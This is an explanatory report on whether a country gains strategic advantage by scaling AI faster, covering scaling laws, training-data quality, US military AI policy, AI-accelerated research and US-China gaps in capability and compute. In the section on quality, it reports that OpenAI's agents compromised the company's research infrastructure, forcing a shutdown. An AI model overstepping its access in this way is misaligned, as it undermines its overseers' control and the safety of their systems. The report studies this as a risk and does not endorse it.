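# Does Scaling AI Faster Give a Country a Strategic Advantage?

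## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from an enormous collection of text to produce text such as answers, summaries, computer code and plans. Developers make these models more capable largely by scaling them, which means using more computing power or data, making the models larger, or giving them more time to run. The United States and China lead the field, and many governments now consider access to AI a source of national power. One side of the dispute holds that the country that scales fastest will gain an advantage over its rivals even if its data and outputs are poor. The other side holds that speed and size bring no strategic clarity, because a model trained on unreliable text repeats its errors more firmly as it grows.

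Suppose two countries start with the same chips and equally good engineers. Country A trains ever larger models on whatever text it can get, and gives each one to its ministries and armed forces as soon as it runs. Country B spends part of each year cleaning its data and testing its models, so it releases them later. After three years, A has the advantage if its models are far ahead and a lead in models is worth a lot. B may well have the advantage if A's officials have spent those years acting on model answers that were fluent but wrong. The gap between the two countries may also never grow large enough to matter.

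American companies look more like A in their appetite for scale and more like B in their care with data, so it would be a mistake to read A as China and B as the United States. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described American companies as racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, in the hope of AI that improves itself and brings runaway advantages. In Lohn's view, China appears to be running a different race. As for data, leading developers put a good deal of work into filtering what they train on.

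### How developers make and scale a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect raw text from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and harmful content. Developers then pretrain the model, a network of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The model receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be slightly better. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained model holds a broad store of information about the world, or at least about what people have written.

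Engineers track this stage with a number called loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A model lowers its loss by predicting its text well, whether the text is true or false. If most documents on a subject repeat the same mistake, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting that mistake.

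In a second round of training, developers may show the model examples of specialised work or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they do not. People can judge the outputs, though in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers instead. Finally, developers connect the model to a chat window, filters, web search and other tools, and put it to use. Each answer it produces then uses additional computing power.

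Scaling can mean increasing the number of weights (model size), the amount of data, the compute (processing power) used in training, or the compute used in answering. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the training compute of the largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest in 2010. Compute used in answering became prominent only in autumn 2024, when OpenAI announced models that do much better on hard problems because they reason at length before responding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from compute used in answering, and less from model size alone. A country that wants to scale as fast as possible therefore has to choose what to scale, and only some of the options depend heavily on the quality of text from the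 web.

Confidence in scaling rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data or compute used to train it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how the idea spread. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that performance improved predictably with model size and training data. OpenAI extended the finding to the type of model now in general use, and later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Gupta and Reddie, who write as critics, think this history led Washington to treat compute as a stand-in for danger, which is much harder to measure than compute.

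Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, point out in *From Data to Victory* (2026) that accuracy also improves with the quality of the data, and that better data lets a developer manage with less of it. Many models, they write, are already short of good text. If they are right, the months B spends cleaning its data also help it build a better model, so the contrast between a fast A and a careful B is less sharp than it looked.

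### What "advantage" can mean

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must be ahead in, by how much, and for how long, to "lead in AI." People in this debate use "advantage" to mean at least three different things, and often switch between them within a paragraph.

Sometimes a strategic advantage means having better models, such as when country A's systems score higher than country B's in mathematics or coding. This kind of advantage is the easiest to measure and the least interesting to a defence ministry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, divides the race into compute, models and applications. The same country may not lead in all three.

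Sometimes they mean national power, in the form of a stronger economy or stronger armed forces. A country has a "strategic advantage" in the proper sense when this power lets it achieve aims against a rival, and the rival cannot soon match or offset it. National power need not come from a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at a given time. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military deploys models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware.

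And sometimes they mean better decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a military command that feeds a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest ways to deter an attack. A country whose leaders got consistently better advice than their rivals could do more with the same forces. Pruet and colleagues use a similar division, considering how AI might change a state's ability to project force, the resources behind its power, and its understanding of its competitors.

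These distinctions hardly matter to anyone who accepts three ideas that, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. The ideas were that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that no rival could resist it. On this view, a lead in models turns into every other kind of lead almost at once. Pruet and colleagues treat such abrupt gains as one limiting case. In the opposite case, capabilities improve gradually as resources grow, and a country that is somewhat behind has little reason to panic.

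### What "strategic clarity" can mean

A government has strategic clarity when it understands its own aims, its situation and its rival accurately enough to choose well between courses of action. More information does not automatically help. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, drawing on long use of language models in military planning, warns against a temptation that "confuses exhaustiveness with clarity". It argues that military campaigns fail because nobody decided which of several competing objectives to give up, and rarely because they lacked information. A model can write a complete, finished-looking plan without making that decision.

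Clarity can also mean that rivals understand each other's position. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, retells a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. Suppose that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the American ships blockading the island had carried autonomous weapons, set to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If Moscow had believed this, the threat might have deterred it more strongly than a human captain's orders. But Washington would have struggled to prove it, and Moscow might have assumed it was a bluff and sailed on. The Americans in this example understand their own position, and the danger comes from the Soviets' inability to see it.

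The two kinds of clarity can conflict. Pruet and colleagues observe that work inside a small data centre might uncover a rival's secrets while remaining invisible from outside. The state that owns the data centre then knows more about its rival, but the rival knows less about it and may assume the worst and strike first. Better information can also make war more likely, since a government that becomes sure of victory may be more willing to fight.

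### The argument for speed

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* states both sides most compactly. It is Caleb Workman's March 2026 account of a closed-door debate at Harvard, in which two teams of students argued over whether American AI policy, including the military's new AI strategy, is enough to protect national security. The team in favour held that the worst risk is technological inferiority, that moving first is the best deterrent, and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Their opponents replied that speed and innovation alone do not produce security, and that winning a race is not a strategy. The organisers assigned the sides, so the debate is better evidence of the arguments than of who believes them.

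According to Workman, neither team discussed the quality of training text. That half of the dispute therefore comes from other writers, and both numbered arguments here are reconstructions that combine points published by different people. The case for speed is as follows.

1. Scale brings capability: more compute, data, size or running time reliably yields a more capable model.
2. Capability brings power: a country with more capable models becomes stronger economically or militarily.
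3. A lead lasts, or compounds, so that a rival cannot soon close it.
4. Poor quality costs less than delay.
5. So the country that scales faster gains a strategic advantage.

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories hold the belief behind premise 1, that the scaling laws will continue to hold, though other researchers are more sceptical. Segal also describes how a lead might compound. If advanced models can take over the work of developing AI, and that work still requires huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, followers may never catch up. By followers, however, Segal means middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union. Applying the same conclusion to the United States and China would require a further argument, because both already build models at or near the frontier.

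Premise 2 is the only link between premise 1, which is about models, and the conclusion, which is about power. Participants in the Belfer Center debate objected that American strategy simply assumes that technological leadership leads to military advantage. Premise 4 is broader than its source. The students who preferred an imperfect strategy today were defending light regulation, and their argument does not settle whether a country can safely be as relaxed about false statements in its training data.

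### The argument against

1. Training text is unreliable.
2. Scale reproduces the errors in that text, and a larger model states them more firmly.
3. Leaders act on what the models produce.
4. So scaling without regard to quality yields confident error and no strategic clarity.

Premise 1 is nearly undisputed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training datasets often contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce after pretraining. Some of the errors are deliberate. Tech Policy Press' *How to manage misinformation in large language models* describes state-backed influence campaigns and commercial content farms on the open internet that try to shape what models learn.

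Premise 2 has the most problems. The same paper on hallucination reports that later training reduces certain inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so models do not inevitably reproduce them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a more recent paper, supports the premise less than its title suggests, because it measures how accuracy decays within a long answer, which is a different fault from a falsehood learned in pretraining. It compares models of different sizes and finds that larger ones start out knowing more but lose accuracy faster as a long factual answer goes on. Between two small models from the same Chinese family, Qwen3, the share of supported facts on one test rose from 37.1% to 51.7% with size, while the measure of decay rose from 13.9% to 48.5%. The larger model was still more accurate overall.

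There is some direct evidence of intent for premise 3. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes American plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects people to lose the ability to supervise machines as they hand over more tasks, and to have to trust systems prone to fabrication, flattery and hidden bias. CNAS nonetheless wants the United States to adopt AI faster, so one can accept premise 3 and still favour speed.

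Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, come nearest to the conclusion. They argue that hurried military adoption, with lower safety thresholds, may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because unreliable systems will lead to strategic, operational and tactical mistakes. Their complaint is mainly about weak safety engineering rather than bad text. The argument also has a gap that none of these authors fills. "No clarity" has to mean no more clarity than officials would have had without the models, and officials without models also rely on incomplete reports and mistaken colleagues.

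The two conclusions are compatible. The case for speed makes a claim about advantage and the case against it makes one about clarity, so country A could finish the three years both stronger and more confused. The two cases conflict over premise 4 of the argument for speed, which concerns how much harm that confusion does compared with being late. Each of the other premises can fail separately and depends on a separate question.

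| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Scale brings capability | Why would faster scaling give a country an advantage at all? |
| Capability brings power | Does a lead in models turn into military or economic power? |
| A lead lasts or compounds | Who is scaling faster, and how long does a lead last? |
| Poor quality costs less than delay | Should a country match a rival that scales without regard to quality? |
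| Training text is unreliable | Does state-controlled or planted text distort models in practice? |
| Scale reproduces errors | When does scale wash errors out, and can later training and checking correct the rest? |
| Leaders act on the outputs | Do faster and larger systems give leaders a clearer view of strategy? |

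## Why would a country that scales AI faster gain an advantage?

The US military has adopted the case for speed as policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wrote that they had to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not estimate either risk or explain how he compared them.

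Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. About three million staff are to have access to leading models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the things that block progress. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Seven flagship projects must show results within six months. One develops AI for everything from campaign planning to the final steps of an attack, and another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, summed up the doctrine as "Speed defines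 victory in the AI era" in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

Nearly all of this concerns how fast the military adopts models that companies have already trained. Hegseth does not recommend training on poor data. He even orders benchmarks for model "objectivity", although he is worried about ideological tuning rather than false statements in the training text. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that a government prefers imperfect systems now to good ones later, but weaker evidence that anyone in Washington wants to scale without regard to quality.

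Hegseth's reasoning is that militaries learn by using AI, and he wants updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". If two armies receive the same model, one might give it to its units at once, hear within days what goes wrong, and install a corrected version the next month, while the other studies it for two years. By then the first army would have corrected the model perhaps twenty times, and its officers would know which jobs it does badly.

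Wider American policy has the same aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that national security requires the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

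The fullest argument that a lead matters is in *2028* (2026), a May essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that such a lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. To secure that lead, it asks Washington to tighten controls on chips, punish Chinese laboratories that train on the outputs of American models, and promote American AI abroad. Each policy would also help Anthropic sell its products or hold back its competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the company is asking for the policies its own forecast depends on. Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it expects an ongoing contest with no finish line.

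These positions draw on three ways that scaling AI faster might create an advantage, all of which are easier to show for a company than for a country.

### Compute buys labour

A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy onto as many chips as are free, giving each copy a separate job. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code editors and web browsers. A country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents, or let the same number work longer on each problem. With enough money and electricity, a country can install a great many chips in a year, but it can't train ten times as many engineers in that time.

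According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company worked fewer hours in total than its research staff until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. By OpenAI's second report in November, the median had risen to $2,400 a day and the agents' hours to 5.7 working days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months with the best agents.

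An agent's working day, though, is a measure of activity and a poor measure of what the agent achieved. Suppose an intelligence agency runs 1,000 agents that each write one report a day, and employs 50 analysts who can each check ten a day. The agency gets 500 usable reports a day. Doubling its chips would add 1,000 daily reports that nobody has time to check. More compute produces more useful labour only where a machine can do the checking or no checking is needed.

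To benefit a country, agents must also do work it needs, but at present they are concentrated in the companies that make them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. The median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Unless US shipyards, government departments and army depots also adopt agents, the productivity gains will be largely confined to software companies.

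The chips must also do work for the country that counts them as its own. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In that case, American hardware supplied labour to China. Hegseth seems aware of the problem of control, at least for the military. He plans to put computing power on the War Department's own bases, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

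### AI that speeds up AI research

If agents can do research, they can do research on AI. A laboratory that uses its current model to write code and run experiments finds improvements sooner. These improvements make the next model a better research assistant, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic adds that finding better methods takes a great many experiments, which require compute, so the side with more chips also discovers more. It writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The runaway advantages in Lohn's testimony would come from this cycle.

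The effect of compounding on a lead is easy to misread. Suppose AI has to advance through four levels, and each level speeds up research, so the steps take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. The follower starts six months after the leader.

| Level | Leader arrives | Follower with equal compute | Follower whose steps take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 8 | month 14 | month 22 |
| 2 | month 12 | month 18 | month 30 |
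| 3 | month 14 | month 20 | month 34 |
| 4 | month 15 | month 21 | month 36 |

With equal compute, the follower stays six months behind. But each level takes less time than the one before, so the leader is one level ahead in month 8 and three levels ahead in month 15. Whether this matters depends on what the leader can do with a three-level lead in the few months before the follower reaches the same level. The lag grows only in the last column, where the follower is slower at every step. Self-improvement therefore doesn't make a lead last longer unless the leader also has an advantage the rival cannot copy, such as more chips. The example also assumes that each level makes research easier faster than the remaining problems get harder, and we don't yet know whether it will.

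One measure of how far the cycle has got is the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents during those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success rates also vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

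This unevenness could slow the whole cycle. OpenAI observes that research depends on many steps going right together, so the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of people's time and become the bottleneck. Compute may become another bottleneck. In the September data, agents did very little of the high-level planning, and in November staff were still complaining about the agents' research judgement. When OpenAI asked about GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people with the ideas behind it, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

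Completed tasks are only one input to progress, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR, an independent group that studies what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

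A laboratory working at 1.9 times the old rate makes almost 23 months of progress in a year. A rival still working at the old rate would fall nearly 11 months further behind each year, or about 5 months at the lower figure of 1.4. A rival that sped up by the same amount would not fall behind, so the advantage depends largely on whether Chinese laboratories get a similar boost from their own agents. METR did not study those laboratories.

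The weakest step in the compounding argument is the one from company to country. Anthropic had most of METR's best evidence redacted, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs can speed up a competitor, the methods behind the acceleration are fairly easy to copy once known, and the lead depends on keeping them secret. American companies also keep these secrets from each other, so the national lead is the lead of whichever laboratory is in front rather than the combined discoveries of all of them.

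A compounding lead would help the United States in particular only if its government had access to models before their release, or were much better than China at putting public ones to use. Hegseth's 30-day deadline runs from a model's public release, and a Chinese engineer who gets round a company's access restrictions could be using the same model on the first day. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own research.

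### Capabilities that pay off at once

Most benefits of AI arrive slowly, because people have to reorganise their work around it. Finding flaws in software is the clearest exception. An agent reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail, and writes a test attack. Running the attack shows whether the guess was right, so the agent can easily discard wrong guesses. One success is immediately useful to a defender, who can repair the flaw, or to an attacker, who can get in through it.

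In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Firefox's developers used it to fix nearly 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. It expects governments to field such capabilities "in weeks, not years".

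Cryptography makes a lead in AI matter more. It protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so someone who finds a shortcut may be able to read the messages or forge signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They will not publish their methods or name dates, and they are moving their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

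This episode shows more directly than any earlier one how a lead in models can become a lead in something a state cares about. For some months, officials of one country knew of weaknesses in systems used worldwide, and as far as has been announced, no other government did. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes such knowledge as becoming private to two laboratories and the officials they consult. The value of that knowledge remains unclear. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice on the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

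The leader's advantage lasts only until a rival catches up or everyone has moved to the new standards, whichever comes first. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so any laboratory with a good enough model can find them, and the companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Two laboratories made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third would too once its models were as capable.

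How much the country gains from the window depends on separate choices by the companies and the government. The companies have to share what they find, as they did here. Agencies, banks and power companies then have to repair their systems before the rival discovers the flaws, and a country that has connected more of its economy to the internet has more to repair. To use the flaws against others as well, the government needs the companies' permission or its own copy of the model. Hegseth's memorandum deals with part of this by requiring contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the AI services the department buys.

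### Does quality matter if the system is good enough?

The arguments so far support scaling quickly. Scaling regardless of quality needs a further argument, because a careful country could use the same mechanisms. Its supporters can start from OpenAI's own figures, which show that the company's researchers run agents all day even though the agents, without help, fail at more than half of the longer tasks. The researchers presumably do this because a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to recognise.

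A rough AI system can be a better choice than a careful one when its results cost little to check. Suppose the rough system succeeds in one attempt out of four at $1 an attempt, and the careful one succeeds in one out of two at $5. If each result costs $1 to check, a good result costs $8 on average from the rough system and $12 from the careful one. If a check costs $10, the figures become $44 and $30, and the careful system is cheaper. So the rough system is better for work such as finding software flaws, where a computer does the checking, and worse for assessing a foreign leader's intentions, where experts need days to check a result, if they can check it at all. The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the rough system learned the same falsehood from a thousand documents, its fourth attempt will probably be wrong in the same way as its first three.

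A country that wants to use AI widely can also make up for lower quality with quantity. Anthropic's essay concedes this, even though the company has reason to stress the value of the best models. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones, but they are cheap and "good enough". China has spread them through its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has spread its own, and the balance of power shifts in China's favour. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. In a swarm, a commander may prefer a thousand adequate drones to a hundred excellent ones, since losing a few to bad decisions changes little.

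However, these systems are less capable than the best ones, which is a different fault from having learned false things. A model can be a few months behind the frontier and still have excellent data. The scenario supports deploying quickly and cheaply, but it gives no particular reason to neglect the training text. Jobs that tolerate error, such as customer service, can be very profitable for a company, but having many cheap systems to do them doesn't help a country if other jobs decide the contest, as they would in a naval war.

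Another argument for scaling faster is that flaws in today's model can be fixed later, but months lost to caution can't be recovered. Hegseth wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", and he requires systems that let users replace a component, such as the model, with a better one at commercial speed. The argument works when people notice failures soon, can fix them, and can live with the damage in the meantime, as with a chatbot that misfiles leave requests.

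More powerful systems may not give a country an advantage if it scales first and repairs flaws later. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with new restrictions, and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company repaired the flaw, but lost some of the speed that the agents had provided. It could also stop work when it chose to, which an army in the middle of a campaign cannot. OpenAI found out what had gone wrong, whereas a government that relaxes its testing to move faster has fewer ways of finding out. A mistaken belief about a rival may produce no visible failure until someone acts on it in a crisis.

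## Who is scaling faster, and how long does a lead last?

The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but its best public models are only about half a year ahead. The reasons its lead isn't larger are also relevant to premise 3 of the argument for speed, that a lead lasts or compounds.

### The gap in capability

Evaluators express the gap in months by testing a Chinese model, finding the American model that did equally well, and counting back to that model's release. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from a Beijing company. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks only at the skills needed for cyberattacks, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

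| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
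| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The last two rows use open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are free to download) as an imperfect stand-in for China. Developers in any country can release such models, but the strongest ones this year have mostly been Chinese.

Other reports say the gap has almost disappeared. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. Both figures are differences in scores, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. DeepSeek V4 got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96% on a public test of graduate-level science, which is now too easy to separate them. On an unpublished test that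 involves rewriting programs in another language, they got 44% and 78%. CAISI's combined scale, which accounts for task difficulty, puts them 460 points apart. That means 14 times the odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The choice of tests explains much of the remaining disagreement. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind on the benchmarks the company chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are the better guide, because developers can tune a model for a public test, or its questions can accidentally leak into the training text. CAISI, as an American government body, is hardly neutral, but it committed to its list of benchmarks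 before seeing the results.

The gap also varies by field. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

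Who is ahead can change within weeks. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December, American companies had released newer models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

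All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December were unreleased, so the American lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the public one. When an American company holds back a model for safety reasons, the measured gap also shrinks, even if no Chinese laboratory has sped up. For released models, a fair central estimate of the lead is six months, with a reasonable range of four to eight. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but in Epoch AI's index, every frontier model up to that December came from the United States.

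### The gap in compute

The same RAND commentary predicted that the United States would keep its advantage in chips, and that part has held up well. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. Parrack estimates a smaller gap between individual companies, with a leading American laboratory having roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

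Nobody publishes a full inventory of either country's chips, so analysts rely on indirect evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images. They then used the amount of heat those units could remove to calculate how much power the servers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the racks. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a common unit.

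Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. The 90% interval for the Horinger estimate is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Cottier and Bye's sales figures suggest that China has not simply spread its chips over more sites, which would have made a comparison of single sites misleading. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, well below the capacity now installed at Colossus 2 alone.

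Huawei is further behind than China as a whole, because Chinese companies also use American chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. American chip exports could narrow China's gap much faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

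### Why nine times the compute buys only a few months

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Kaplan, writing for Anthropic in December 2026, says that this algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scores 145 on the index, against 126 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although it probably took about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores 147. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot, though it labels the estimate speculative. Even if that is several times too high, xAI used far more compute to score only two points higher.

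*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a capability costs the leader $90 million today, and a rival has $10 million to spend, one ninth of the leader's budget. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, or about a fifth every month, it will be $25 million after six months and $10 million after a little over ten. The rival could then afford what the leader could afford at the start. In general, the wait in years is the logarithm of the budget ratio divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year, which here is log 9 / log 13, or 0.86.

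| Leader's budget, as a multiple of the rival's | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 9 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 18 | 14 months | 19 months |

The leader also advances in the meantime, so the rival stays the same number of months behind for as long as the two rates hold. The table shows that extra chips add little to the lead. At the faster rate, a leader that doubles its chip advantage from 9-fold to 18-fold gains only about three months. The first row, which uses Parrack's ratio between individual laboratories, comes close to the lag that evaluators measure. The match may be partly luck, because the 13-fold figure describes the cost of getting answers from a model and is a weaker guide to the cost of training one.

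The calculation also assumes that the rival's costs fall as fast as the leader's, which is true only if better methods reach the rival. Many do, because much of the field is open. Under American chip restrictions, Chinese companies have released dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW. A laboratory can download a competitor's open model, see how it works and build on it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. With so many developers, one company's failure matters less to China than it would to the United States. American companies can also learn from the open Chinese models.

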